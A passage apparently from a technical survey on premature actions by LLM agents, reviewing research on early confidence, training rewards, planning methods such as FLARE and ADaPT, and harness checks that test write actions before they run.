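Settling halfway need not be premature. The model could see the whole maze from the start, so it may have found the route by then and spent the remaining text confirming it. It could also still change its mind. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that its second choice was correct, it always switched if the probability of its eventual choice was below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. (A bare assertion is a poor reason to switch, so this is not evidence of good judgement either.)

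Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, applied a similar method to questions that involve no tools. They stopped the model at eleven points between the beginning and end of its reasoning, asked for an answer each time, and measured how often it matched the final answer. They called the model prematurely confident if the match rate was high at the beginning and barely rose.

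Another model counted the flaws in the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models. On common-sense questions, prematurely confident responses contained an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 when confidence built up gradually. On graduate-level science questions, the averages were 2.78 and 2.50, a similar gap but a much smaller one in proportion. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the model had chosen the answer first. But a model may also answer an easy question correctly at once, in which case its early confidence would be justified.

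A training experiment gives stronger evidence that early confidence does harm. It used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. Gai and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. They then trained a second copy with an adjustment that favours gradual progress:

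P = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

c₁ to c₆ are the shares of correct answers when the model has to answer at six evenly spaced points. Training subtracts a multiple of P from the reward signal. If the model is correct at every point, P is 0 and the reward stays the same. P is −0.9 if the model is correct only at the last three points, so the reward rises.

On a hard version of the puzzle, the adjustment raised accuracy from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%. Part of this improvement came from giving credit for partial progress in failed attempts. Adjusting only the successful attempts still raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. On an easier version, the full adjustment raised accuracy only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

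In these puzzles, all the information is available from the start, whereas an agent may later receive a tool result that should overturn its first idea. The experiments make it plausible that an agent that settles on an idea early will reason badly about such a result, but they don't test this.

### When repeated runs agree

Running an agent several times and checking whether the runs converge might reveal early commitment. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this convergence inside the model. They ran a ReAct agent with Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents what it has processed so far.

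When the hidden states for a question were similar across runs, the runs also tended to have similar lengths. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions but only −0.02 on hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

The signal also did not separate right commitments from wrong ones. The average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on 21 questions where the runs mostly agreed on a wrong answer. The ranges overlapped, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

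Shared evidence explains much of this. Runs that retrieve the same passages will have similar hidden states and take similar paths, whether the passages are helpful or misleading. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in run length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the analysis controlled for text similarity, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction.

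Mehta and Datta also told the agent partway through a run to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy didn't improve. A more consistent agent may simply repeat the same mistake. They note that none of their experiments shows an agent rejecting a correction, which is what would make an early commitment premature.

A developer can test for that with two versions of a task that differ only in the decisive record, which shows charge C2 as a duplicate in one version and as a separate purchase in the other. The developer pauses each run just before the agent reads the record, asks a copy of the agent what it intends to do, and then lets the original continue. If the copy intends to refund C2 and the original refunds it in both versions, the agent has failed to revise its plan. If the copy intends to refund C2 but the original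 doesn't refund it when the record shows a separate purchase, the early preference did no harm.

### Whether training rewards acting

Another explanation is that training teaches agents to act early. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final result. If a charge happens to qualify for a refund, an agent that refunds it without checking then gets the same reward as one that checks first.

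This alone would not favour guessing, because some guesses fail. Suppose that 95% of the charges in the training tasks qualify for a refund. An agent that always refunds will average a reward of 0.95 per task, while an agent that checks first would average 1 if checking did not reduce its reward. If checking reduces the reward by 0.1, perhaps because training penalises long runs, the careful agent averages only 0.9 and training will favour guessing. So the hypothesis is most plausible when guesses nearly always succeed in training or when checking greatly reduces the reward.

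Several experiments show that rewards affect how often models use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant tag to the factual questions and rewarded only correct final answers. After training, they put the tag on simple maths problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the extra searches.

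When Yang and colleagues reduced the reward by 0.5 for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary, the effect vanished. This is good evidence that rewarding only final answers can leave a bad habit in place. Tags on the maths problems, however, caused little unnecessary use of code, apparently because the model had not improved at those problems during training.

Rewarding a model for using tools has a more direct effect. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, a bonus for tool use raised the share of attempts that used a tool from about 20% to 100%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool also increased tool use, though much less clearly in a model already familiar with the tool.

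Rewards can also make agents too cautious. In *ASTRA* (2026), rewarding the share of subtasks completed made tool calls multiply until training collapsed, while rewarding subtasks completed per tool call made the agent too cautious to handle tasks with several steps. Training was stable with a reward that combined the two.

Tool use can grow during training even without a bonus for using tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls during training that rewarded only correct answers. But most of the calls in these experiments search, calculate or enlarge part of an image, and don't change any records. A model that learns to make more of these calls might even check more before it acts.

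The task-swapping experiments by Liu and colleagues are more relevant here because they include actions such as moving objects and buying products. After they trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, the rate at which it repeated an action that a new task had made wrong rose from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop and from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld.

Training models only to imitate recorded runs also increased this fault. In ALFWorld, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.6% to 42.9%. Imitation training doesn't reward acting, so such a reward can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict the recorded action from the recent history, so it has little need to learn how the action depends on the task.

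Evidence on early confidence is also mixed. Gai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes led a small model to answer without reasoning, but also that larger models were more prematurely confident than smaller ones before any reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on noughts and crosses and on games in which a player has to discover which option gives the highest reward. The training made the models try more options and narrowed the gap between their knowledge and their actions.

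None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewards on premature write actions. To do so, a developer could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, rewarding one whenever the final records were correct and the other only if it had also gathered the required evidence before each write. The developer would then test both copies and the original agent on new tasks, including some that need no change, like the already-fixed bugs in FixedBench. If only the first copy acted early more often than the original, its reward would be the likely cause, provided the second copy had not simply stopped acting.

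## Planning before the first action

An agent that never works out what the whole task requires may do better if it has to plan before it acts. Its designer must decide how far ahead it plans, how it divides the task and when it revises the plan. If the agent plans only the next step, it can't tell whether that step will use up materials it needs later. Planning the whole task can reveal such conflicts, but the plan may depend on facts that the agent hasn't looked up yet.

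### Planning the remaining steps

In *Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a ReAct-style agent writes out all the steps it still expects to take, through to its final answer. The harness runs only the first step. The agent then summarises what it has done and uses the new result to rewrite the remaining steps. For example, an agent handling a reported duplicate charge might plan to look up both charges, check the refund rules, refund one charge and tell the customer. If the lookup shows two separate purchases, the agent can drop the refund from its next plan.

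Rawat and colleagues tested Pre-Act on Almita, a set of customer-service conversations. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced 44.3% of the reference actions under ReAct and 54.5% under Pre-Act. In simulated conversations covering five kinds of request, its average completion rate rose from 32% to 64%. The gains were uneven, with completion rising from 0% to 52% on an internet-connection task but only from 60% to 66% on a delivery task. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 82% after training that included Pre-Act examples.

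In these conversations, GPT-4 played the customer and judged whether the agent had reached a series of milestones in the right order, so a higher score suggests the agent took fewer steps out of order. But Rawat and colleagues didn't count how often the agent changed something before making the necessary lookups.

### Simulating the consequences

The steps in a written plan may sound sensible and still lead to a dead end. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues propose FLARE, a method that replaces greedy scoring with simulation. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Before each real action, it works as follows:

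1. A language model proposes a limited number of feasible actions.
2. FLARE simulates sequences that begin with these actions, by default three steps long.
3. A language model scores each simulated sequence as a whole by comparing it with others. If a sequence closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score.
4. FLARE passes the score back to every action in the sequence, including the first.
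5. After repeated simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest value.
6. The agent observes the new state and plans again from there.

To choose which action a to simulate next from state s, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Q(s, a) combines the scores of the simulations that used action a, N(s) is the number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) is the number of times FLARE has tried action a there. The second term favours actions that FLARE has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.

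Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments any agent that relies only on local scores earns no reward, while an agent that looks ahead by simulating one step of each option earns the maximum. In the pickaxe task, an agent whose local score favours sticks makes the unneeded second batch of sticks. Simulating one craft of each kind would show that a second pickaxe completes the task.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that one step is enough. In the earlier choice between oak and birch planks, neither batch of sticks completes the task, so simulating one craft gives the agent no reason to prefer birch. The agent has to simulate a second craft to find that making sticks from oak leaves none for the pressure plate.

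The proof also assumes that the simulation follows the environment's true rules. A crafting program can meet this condition with simple arithmetic. But an agent considering a refund can't simulate the contents of a record it hasn't read. FLARE is therefore better suited to cases where the agent hasn't finished reasoning about the facts it has than to cases where it is missing facts.

The main tests used three sets of knowledge-graph questions and two existing agent designs, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph. The table shows how many percentage points FLARE added to the accuracy of greedy choice, with Think-on-Graph first and Plan-on-Graph second:

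| Model | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 8.1 | 11.8 / 10.9 | 9.2 / 16.5 |
| Llama 70B | 12.7 / 9.4 | 10.5 / 12.4 | 8.3 / 13.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0 / 10.9 | 13.2 / 8.8 | 8.9 / 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 / 10.2 | 12.1 / 13.8 | 7.6 / 12.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of the six comparisons. Part of the gain came from a simpler form of lookahead, which averaged 66.5% on CWQ, compared with 59.8% for greedy choice and 71.8% for FLARE. FLARE also recovered from its first mistake in 29.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the greedy agent. FLARE's remaining failures came mainly from looping, stopping early or exploring too little.

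In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with FLARE completed 77.8% of its tasks. A tree search that committed to its whole chosen sequence completed 73.5%, which suggests that committing to one action at a time helps. An agent trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as the FLARE agent without this kind of search, completing 77.4%.

Simulation takes a lot of computation, and FLARE depends on limiting it. In one efficiency test, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens with its limit on proposed actions and 61,000 without it, for similar accuracy.

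### Full plans and step-by-step planning in data tasks

FLARE plans again after every action. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is necessary for answering questions from databases and documents. The step-by-step agent chose one tool call at a time. The full-plan agent wrote out every call before running any, and replanned only when a call failed or returned no valid result. Both agents had the same tools, the same ten worked examples and nearly identical instructions.

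They ran both agents three times on about 3,000 questions, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. Four of the datasets use structured knowledge bases. The fifth combines up to five HotpotQA questions into one task. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, step by step relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
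| KQA Pro | 86.2% | 85.9% | 2.7–4.7 times |
| GrailQA | 77.4% | 73.5% | 1.6–3.6 times |
| WebQSP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 3.1–3.7 times |
| GraphQ | 65.2% | 60.3% | 1.3–3.5 times |
| Combined HotpotQA | 56.0% | 58.3% | 1.4–1.9 times |

The two agents scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. Two of the exceptions were with Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 15 points lower on GrailQA and 17 points lower on GraphQ when working step by step. In the third, Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher on the combined HotpotQA tasks when working step by step.

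On GrailQA, Gemini repeated an identical call in 29.3% of tasks when working step by step, but in only 1.9% when working with a full plan. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a new plan all the way to the goal makes a model less likely to repeat the same call.

The step-by-step agent used more input because it reread the tool descriptions and history before every call. But only GPT-5-mini consistently wrote less text with a full plan.

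Both sets of experiments include WebQSP and GrailQA, but these results are compatible with FLARE's because the agents differed. Wang and colleagues' greedy agent chose actions by a local score, whereas Otani and colleagues' step-by-step agent could think several calls ahead. Neither of Otani and colleagues' agents simulated what its calls would return. The comparison shows that, in well-defined data tasks, a capable model usually doesn't need to replan after every call.

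The results apply much less to refunds or crafting, because the calls in these tasks only retrieve or process information. They are a good reason to let an agent plan its lookups together, but not to let it plan a series of refunds before it has seen the records.

### Splitting the task

A long plan is easier to manage if the agent can break it into parts. ADaPT, the 2023 method for which Prasad and colleagues built TextCraft, does this only when the agent gets stuck:

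1. An executor, which works like a ReAct agent, attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it fails, a planner splits the task into a few subtasks, typically three to five.
3. The program applies the same procedure to each subtask, up to a fixed depth.

The planner joins subtasks with AND if the agent must complete all of them in sequence, and with OR if completing any one is enough. To find a mug, for example, the agent can look on the countertop OR in the cabinet.

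With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 52% of TextCraft tasks, compared with 19% for ReAct and 27% for an agent with a single fixed plan. ADaPT raised the success rate from 26.9% to 78.2% on recipe trees of depth 2, and from 1.8% to 38.7% at depth 3. Prasad and colleagues allowed the competing methods a similar number of model calls, so extra calls don't explain the gains.

ADaPT lets the executor act first and calls the planner only after a failure. This is a weakness in a remedy for premature action, but it isn't apparent in TextCraft, where materials are unlimited. With a fixed stock of 8 planks, the executor might use them up before the planner is called.

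Splitting a task can also cause the error it is meant to prevent, if the planner makes each of two pickaxes a separate subtask with its own batch of sticks. The planner should therefore add up the materials needed for the whole task before dividing it.

Later systems have matched or passed ADaPT's score. *SCOPE* (2025) reports 56% on TextCraft for a planner with only 11 million parameters, although it was trained on TextCraft runs generated from the recipe trees. Cao and colleagues reran ADaPT and got 48% with GPT-4 but only 26%, half the original figure, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model. Prasad and colleagues had used a completion model for TextCraft because the chat versions did worse, which may explain the lower GPT-3.5 score.

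More recently, Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to delegate subtasks to copies of itself, using medium-difficulty TextCraft-Synth tasks. It completed 88% of the hard tasks, compared with 20% for a version trained to work alone. On the hard tasks that both completed, the delegating agent took more steps (694 versus 252) but less time (73 seconds versus 180), because its copies could work at the same time.

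Giving a model the option to delegate helps much less without training. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the option raised an untrained model's average on TextCraft-Synth only from 23.1% to 26.4% and lowered its score on easy tasks. Gandhi and colleagues' training method raised the average to 68.9%.

Lyu and colleagues then added a form of goal check. Before a copy starts work, the parent agent writes weighted criteria for success, which it can't change later to fit whatever the copy produces. Using the scores as rewards in training raised the average to 72.3%, and training the model to write better criteria raised it to 74.8%. However, like TextCraft-Synth's own check on delegated parts, such criteria can't detect when the parent orders the wrong item.

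### Writing plans as pseudocode

In PGPO, a method from Cao and colleagues, the agent writes a plan before its first action. The plan consists of short steps that resemble program code, followed by the specific objects in the task. A plan to heat an apple begins with a step such as "object_name, location = locate_object(candidate_locations)". Later steps use the variable "location", so the agent can plan to take the apple before it knows where the apple is.

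The model first learns to imitate recorded runs that include plans. It then attempts the tasks itself, and further training teaches it to prefer the better of two runs, using two kinds of comparison. The first uses the final reward to score the plan and the run that follows it together. The second measures how well the agent follows a good plan by continuing the task five times from an early step and averaging the rewards.

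Llama-2-7B completed 43% of TextCraft tasks when trained with PGPO, compared with 28% for imitation without plans and 35% for the best competing training method. When Cao and colleagues replaced PGPO's pseudocode plans with ordinary language and changed nothing else, the model completed 40%, so the pseudocode itself added only three points. The pseudocode made more difference on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where the average score was 76.9% with pseudocode and 71.6% with ordinary language.

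PGPO also reduced the share of ALFWorld runs containing an invalid action. On familiar tasks, the share was 23.6%, compared with 30.7% for the next-best method. This is only indirect evidence about premature action, since premature actions are usually valid.

### When the plan itself comes too early

The main objection to planning first is that a complete plan made before the agent has looked at its environment is itself a premature commitment. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a ten-step plan to put a clean mug on a desk, written before the agent knows where to find a mug. If the agent guesses the wrong location, the later steps may fail too.

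*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection in a nine-room maze with hidden connections and in a simplified version of ALFWorld. Its conservative agents relied only on what they had observed and planned as far as an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room. Its aggressive agents filled in every missing fact with an assumption, planned to the final goal and replanned only when the environment rejected an action.

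Both kinds of agent had similar success rates. In the maze, the conservative agents had far fewer failed attempts but made more model calls. Aggressive agents that received accurate statistics about the layout made about 40% fewer calls than conservative ones. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and had far more failed attempts. The results in ALFWorld were broadly similar when the model wrote the plan itself, but the aggressive agents had fewer failed attempts when the model wrote a formal description for a separate planning program.

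The aggressive agents also treated statistics almost as facts. If one room lay to the west of another 83% of the time, they tended to plan as if it always did. Every test used accurate statistics, so misleading ones might do more harm. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning for familiar, low-stakes settings and conservative planning for unfamiliar, high-stakes ones.

But a plan can cover the whole task without guessing the missing facts. Otani and colleagues' full-plan agent could refer to the result of an earlier call before that call had run, and PGPO's plans similarly refer to a location that the agent still has to find. An agent can also plan to look up charge C2 and refund it only if it is a duplicate, which sets the order of the steps but leaves the refund decision until after the lookup.

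When an agent has to guess, replanning answers the objection only if the agent discovers a wrong guess in time to correct it. A rejected move in the maze leaves the agent where it was, and a failed database query changes nothing. But a premature refund usually goes through without an error, so an agent that replans only after errors will continue to the next step.

Before its first write action, an agent that changes records should make the lookups that could change its plan. It should also replan when a result differs from what the plan assumed, even if there was no error. Pre-Act and FLARE both replan after every action, which gives the agent a chance to notice such differences, but only after the action has taken effect.

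Some evidence suggests that agents plan better after they have explored. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals after one round of replanning, but the share of steps in their ordinary-language plans that perfectly matched a human-written plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. An evaluator who compares plans with a reference plan could therefore reject the more workable one.

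### Checking a crafting plan

In a crafting task, a program can check the plan against the goal instead. One TextCraft task in *Multi²* (2026) includes these recipes:

- 4 blackstone make 4 polished blackstone.
- 6 polished blackstone make 4 polished blackstone stairs.
- 2 polished blackstone make 1 polished blackstone pressure plate.

Suppose an agent has a fixed stock of 8 blackstone and has to make 4 polished blackstone stairs and 1 polished blackstone pressure plate. The plan check would make four comparisons:

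| Comparison | What the task requires | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Total demand | 6 + 2 = 8 polished blackstone, or two batches | Planning three batches by rounding up separately for the stairs and the plate |
| Stock | All 8 blackstone | Using 3 blackstone to make slabs, which leaves too few for two batches |
| Order | 6 polished blackstone in hand before crafting the stairs | Crafting the stairs after the first batch, when there are only 4 |
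| Final count | 4 polished stairs and 1 polished plate | Making 4 ordinary blackstone stairs |

The last mistake would do the most damage. The environment would accept the craft because the same task has a recipe that turns 6 blackstone into 4 ordinary stairs. The agent would then have 2 blackstone left and could no longer make either item.

To make these comparisons, the program first calculates the total demand with the formula for recipe trees. It then runs the plan on a copy of the inventory, subtracting the ingredients and adding the products at each step. If a count would fall below zero, either an ingredient is short or the steps are in the wrong order. At the end, the program compares the simulated inventory with the goal. The demand calculation is necessary because a plan with an unneeded batch would pass the simulation if there were plenty of blackstone.

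The agent has to look up the recipes and the current stock before the program can check the plan. If the agent also gives the program the goal and has misread the number of stairs, the program will approve a plan for the wrong quantity. The program should therefore take the goal from the original instruction where possible.

### Keeping to the plan

Even a correct plan doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave agents their own plans, let them work in an ordinary ReAct loop, and checked whether they carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12.1% and 67.9% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents generally kept to short plans more often than long ones. On ALFWorld, no run with a plan of more than ten steps passed, although few plans were that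 long.

Some of these departures from the plan may have been sensible, since an agent should abandon a plan that turns out to be wrong. But software that enforced the plan's structure raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

The ALFWorld gain may not carry over to tasks with irreversible actions. The best method on ALFWorld was search, in which the agent carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the most promising run. An agent can't do that when it has only one stock of blackstone or one customer to refund. The harness can instead hold the agent to the plan that passed the check. Whenever the agent proposes to depart from that plan, the harness can check the remaining steps again using the current stock.

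## Checking each action before it runs

A pre-action check runs each time the agent proposes a write action. The harness holds the action back, tests it and runs it if it passes. Unlike a plan check, which runs before the agent has changed anything, a pre-action check can use everything the agent has learned since it made its plan.

### Four design choices

The designer must first decide which actions trigger the check. Actions that only read data usually run unchecked. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) identifies write actions from the type of web request each tool makes, since GET requests only return data while POST, PUT and DELETE requests change it. If a tool's request type isn't available, a language model classifies the tool from its description. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) instead uses a few critical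 actions selected by hand, such as pressing "Buy Now" in WebShop. A short list means fewer checks, but the harness will run any harmful action missing from the list without checking it.

The checker can be a program, a language model or a person. A program is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it tests only the rules someone has written. A language model can assess whether an email amounts to cancelling a meeting, though it may get it wrong.

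The designer also decides what evidence the checker may use. A checker given only the agent's history can catch an action that conflicts with something the agent has already seen, but it can't supply a missing fact. To do that, it needs to make its own lookups, and the harness has to restrict it to read actions so that the check doesn't change any records.

When a check rejects an action, the agent usually receives the reason and proposes another. Most designs limit the number of attempts to prevent an endless loop, and several then run the last proposal even if it was rejected. The TextCraft rules in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* do this after five retries. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a check called BlackSwan, which does the same after three redrafts. Running a rejected action is tolerable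 in a benchmark, but for a large refund the harness should stop and ask a person.

### Rules about preconditions

The simplest rule requires one event to come before another. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the harness intercepts every write action until the agent has successfully logged a verification, and asks the agent to verify first. None of the agent's 467 write calls ran before verification, while 4.3% of the same agent's write calls did without the rule. Task success was 49.0% with the rule and 46.2% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rule tests only whether a verification has taken place, so an agent can still pass by verifying one thing and then changing another.

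*Soteria* (2026) enforces rules such as reading the workspace before writing a file. In one run without enforcement, Gemini 3 Flash fetched a list of experiments and immediately wrote its results file without looking at the template already in the folder. The agent broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks without enforcement and in none with it. Enforcement also reduced the number of writes from 281 to 62, while the number of reads stayed about the same. However, some of the 21 tasks may not involve premature action, because one rule requires reading a file back after writing it.

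A language model can write some of the rules from a record of an agent's past actions. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* ran a GPT-4o agent on 50 TextCraft training tasks, which produced 497 actions that the environment accepted and 219 that it refused. A language model then compared the two groups and wrote seven candidate rules as short Python functions. The method discards any rule that would have blocked an accepted action, then repeatedly picks the rule that catches the most refused actions not yet covered. This left three rules, which check whether the requested quantity matches a recipe and whether the agent has enough of each ingredient, counting only the stock that the agent has seen or can infer from its own actions.

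The complete system solved 94% of 100 TextCraft tasks, compared with 62% for ReAct. It also gives the agent examples from earlier successful runs, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. The rules' separate effect is known only for ALFWorld, where removing them lowered the success rate from 94.8% to 85.8% and raised the share of invalid actions from 11.8% to 26.3%.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often rules of this kind raise false alarms, using 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to operate a computer. A program checked that each command had valid syntax, named an existing tool and used options that the tool accepted. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

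All the false alarms came from the option check, which relies on incomplete help pages. The other two checks made no mistakes, because they can test directly on the computer whether a command is well formed and whether a tool exists. Althoubi therefore lets those two block a command, while a suspicious option only produces a warning. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors, but the test's artificial errors included none of that kind, and real agents might make some.

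The second part of the study, on edits to program files, is closer to premature action. An agent may read a file, plan to replace lines 40 to 52, and send the edit after the file has changed. When the text had moved by one line, edits that used line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of the files. An edit that quotes the code it replaces can be checked against the current file, and with exact matching it fails if the quoted code isn't there.

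Althoubi's own method also accepts an inexact match if it is close enough and clearly better than the next candidate. It put one edit in the wrong place in 8,320 trials, but when a file had changed, it applied only 51% of edits, compared with 98% for a looser method. Similarly, a refund tool could require the agent to state the charge's amount and status, and refuse the call if either differed from the current record.

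### A legal craft that wastes materials

None of these rules would stop the agent from crafting the second batch of sticks in the pickaxe example, because that action is legal. Althoubi states explicitly that such checks establish whether an action can be carried out, not whether it is the right one.

This gap is hard to close with more data because of how *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* learns its rules. The method counts an action as invalid only if the environment refuses it, and TextCraft accepts wasteful crafts. If the training runs include even one unneeded batch of sticks, the method will treat that craft as valid and discard any rule that would have blocked it.

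In a crafting task, a programmer can add the missing rule by running the demand calculation before each craft and blocking any craft the goal no longer requires. Few other tasks allow such a calculation, so designers have turned to language models to judge whether an action serves the goal.

### Reviewing the previous action

In ReBAct, the method from *Reflect before Act* (Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2025), each time the model chooses its next action, it also reconsiders the previous one in the same call. If the model judges the previous action wrong, the harness runs a corrected version. Otherwise, the harness runs the next action as planned.

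With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReBAct solved 99.5% of 200 TextCraft tasks, compared with 99% for ADaPT and 80% for ReAct. ReBAct solved just one more task than ADaPT. TextCraft is too easy for this model to show which of those two methods is better, though both clearly improve on ReAct.

Despite ReBAct's name, the model reviews each action only after the harness has carried it out and the environment has responded. This works well in TextCraft, where corrections took up 22.8% of the model calls, largely because the agent kept trying to fetch items that it had to craft. The environment rejects such a request without using up any materials. But if the agent has already turned its last spare planks into sticks, a correct review comes too late. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for emails, since an agent can send an apology afterward but can't take the original email back.

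### Inferring what the agent is trying to do

Fang and colleagues' method, InferAct, runs before the action. When the agent attempts a critical action, a model reads the history of actions and results, writes down the task the agent appears to be carrying out, and compares it with the user's request. In one WebShop run, the agent was about to buy custom-sized blackout shades when the user had asked for 66 × 66 inches. InferAct detected the mismatch, which the other methods in the comparison missed.

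The comparison is one-way, so buying a grey bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a bench, but buying just any bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. If the action comes partway through a task, InferAct also checks whether the agent is making progress towards the request.

InferAct detected wrong actions better than the competing methods in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, on a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms. However, the share of its alerts that were correct varied widely with the model doing the checking. In ALFWorld, it was about 64% with Llama 3 70B and about 35% with GPT-4 Turbo, based on the published scores. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes considered things the task didn't mention, such as whether an apple needed slicing before the agent heated it.

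An alert goes to the user, who decides whether the action is wrong. In a simulation, GPT-4 Turbo played the user. It had the correct answers but could review at most half of the tasks. After three rounds of feedback, the agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. It reached 57.0% when the simulated user reviewed every task.

InferAct makes no lookups of its own, so it can't discover a fact that the agent never retrieved. It would probably also miss the second batch of sticks, because an agent that makes more sticks after making sticks and a pickaxe looks exactly like an agent making two pickaxes.

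### Looking for evidence that an action is right

ACCORD adds the lookups. Whenever the agent proposes a write action, a second model, the grounding agent, receives the proposal, the history and the user's instruction. It then works as follows:

1. It lists the conditions in the instruction and the assumptions behind the action, such as which of two people named John the agent means.
2. It searches the history for evidence on each point.
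3. It makes read-only lookups for anything the history doesn't settle.
4. It approves the action, or rejects it and reports what the agent should look at.

If the grounding agent still can't tell whether the action is right, it is instructed to approve it. After a rejection, the harness replaces the failed proposal in the agent's history with the evidence. In one example, a user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items. The agent is about to order the whole cart when a check of the cart reveals the extra items. The agent can then order only what is on the list.

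The two kinds of evidence match the two forms of premature action, missing facts and unfinished reasoning. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs of a GPT-5-mini agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. A language model attributed 11 of the failures to information the agent never retrieved and 10 to information it had seen but overlooked. In ALFWorld, a script attributed 8 of 30 failures to the first cause and 20 to the second. But the script counts a run as "overlooked" even if the agent saw the object it needed and never picked it up, which is a failure to act.

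On AppWorld's harder set of tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Most of GPT-5-mini's gain came from ACCORD's instructions to the main agent to explore first and to inspect data instead of guessing its contents. Those instructions alone raised the rate to 60.4%, and the grounding agent's check added the other 2.2 points. The check added more on the ordinary tasks, where the instructions raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 63.7% to 72.0% and the check raised it to 78.0%.

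The lookups seem to matter. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini criticise and refine each proposed write without consulting the environment, its success rate fell slightly on both sets of tasks. The model often rejected actions because of its incorrect assumptions.

### Looking for evidence that an action is wrong

Oh and colleagues argue that a wrong action can pass every test of whether it is right. Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation and still charge somebody who cancelled by text message. BlackSwan therefore looks for evidence against the action, in three stages:

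1. **Expect.** The model states what this particular action should accomplish.
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which that statement could turn out to be false. The prompt suggests kinds of error to look for, including the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value and something already in the environment that changes the result.
3. **Test.** It uses the history and read-only lookups to label each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A suspicion is deferred if no available evidence can settle it.

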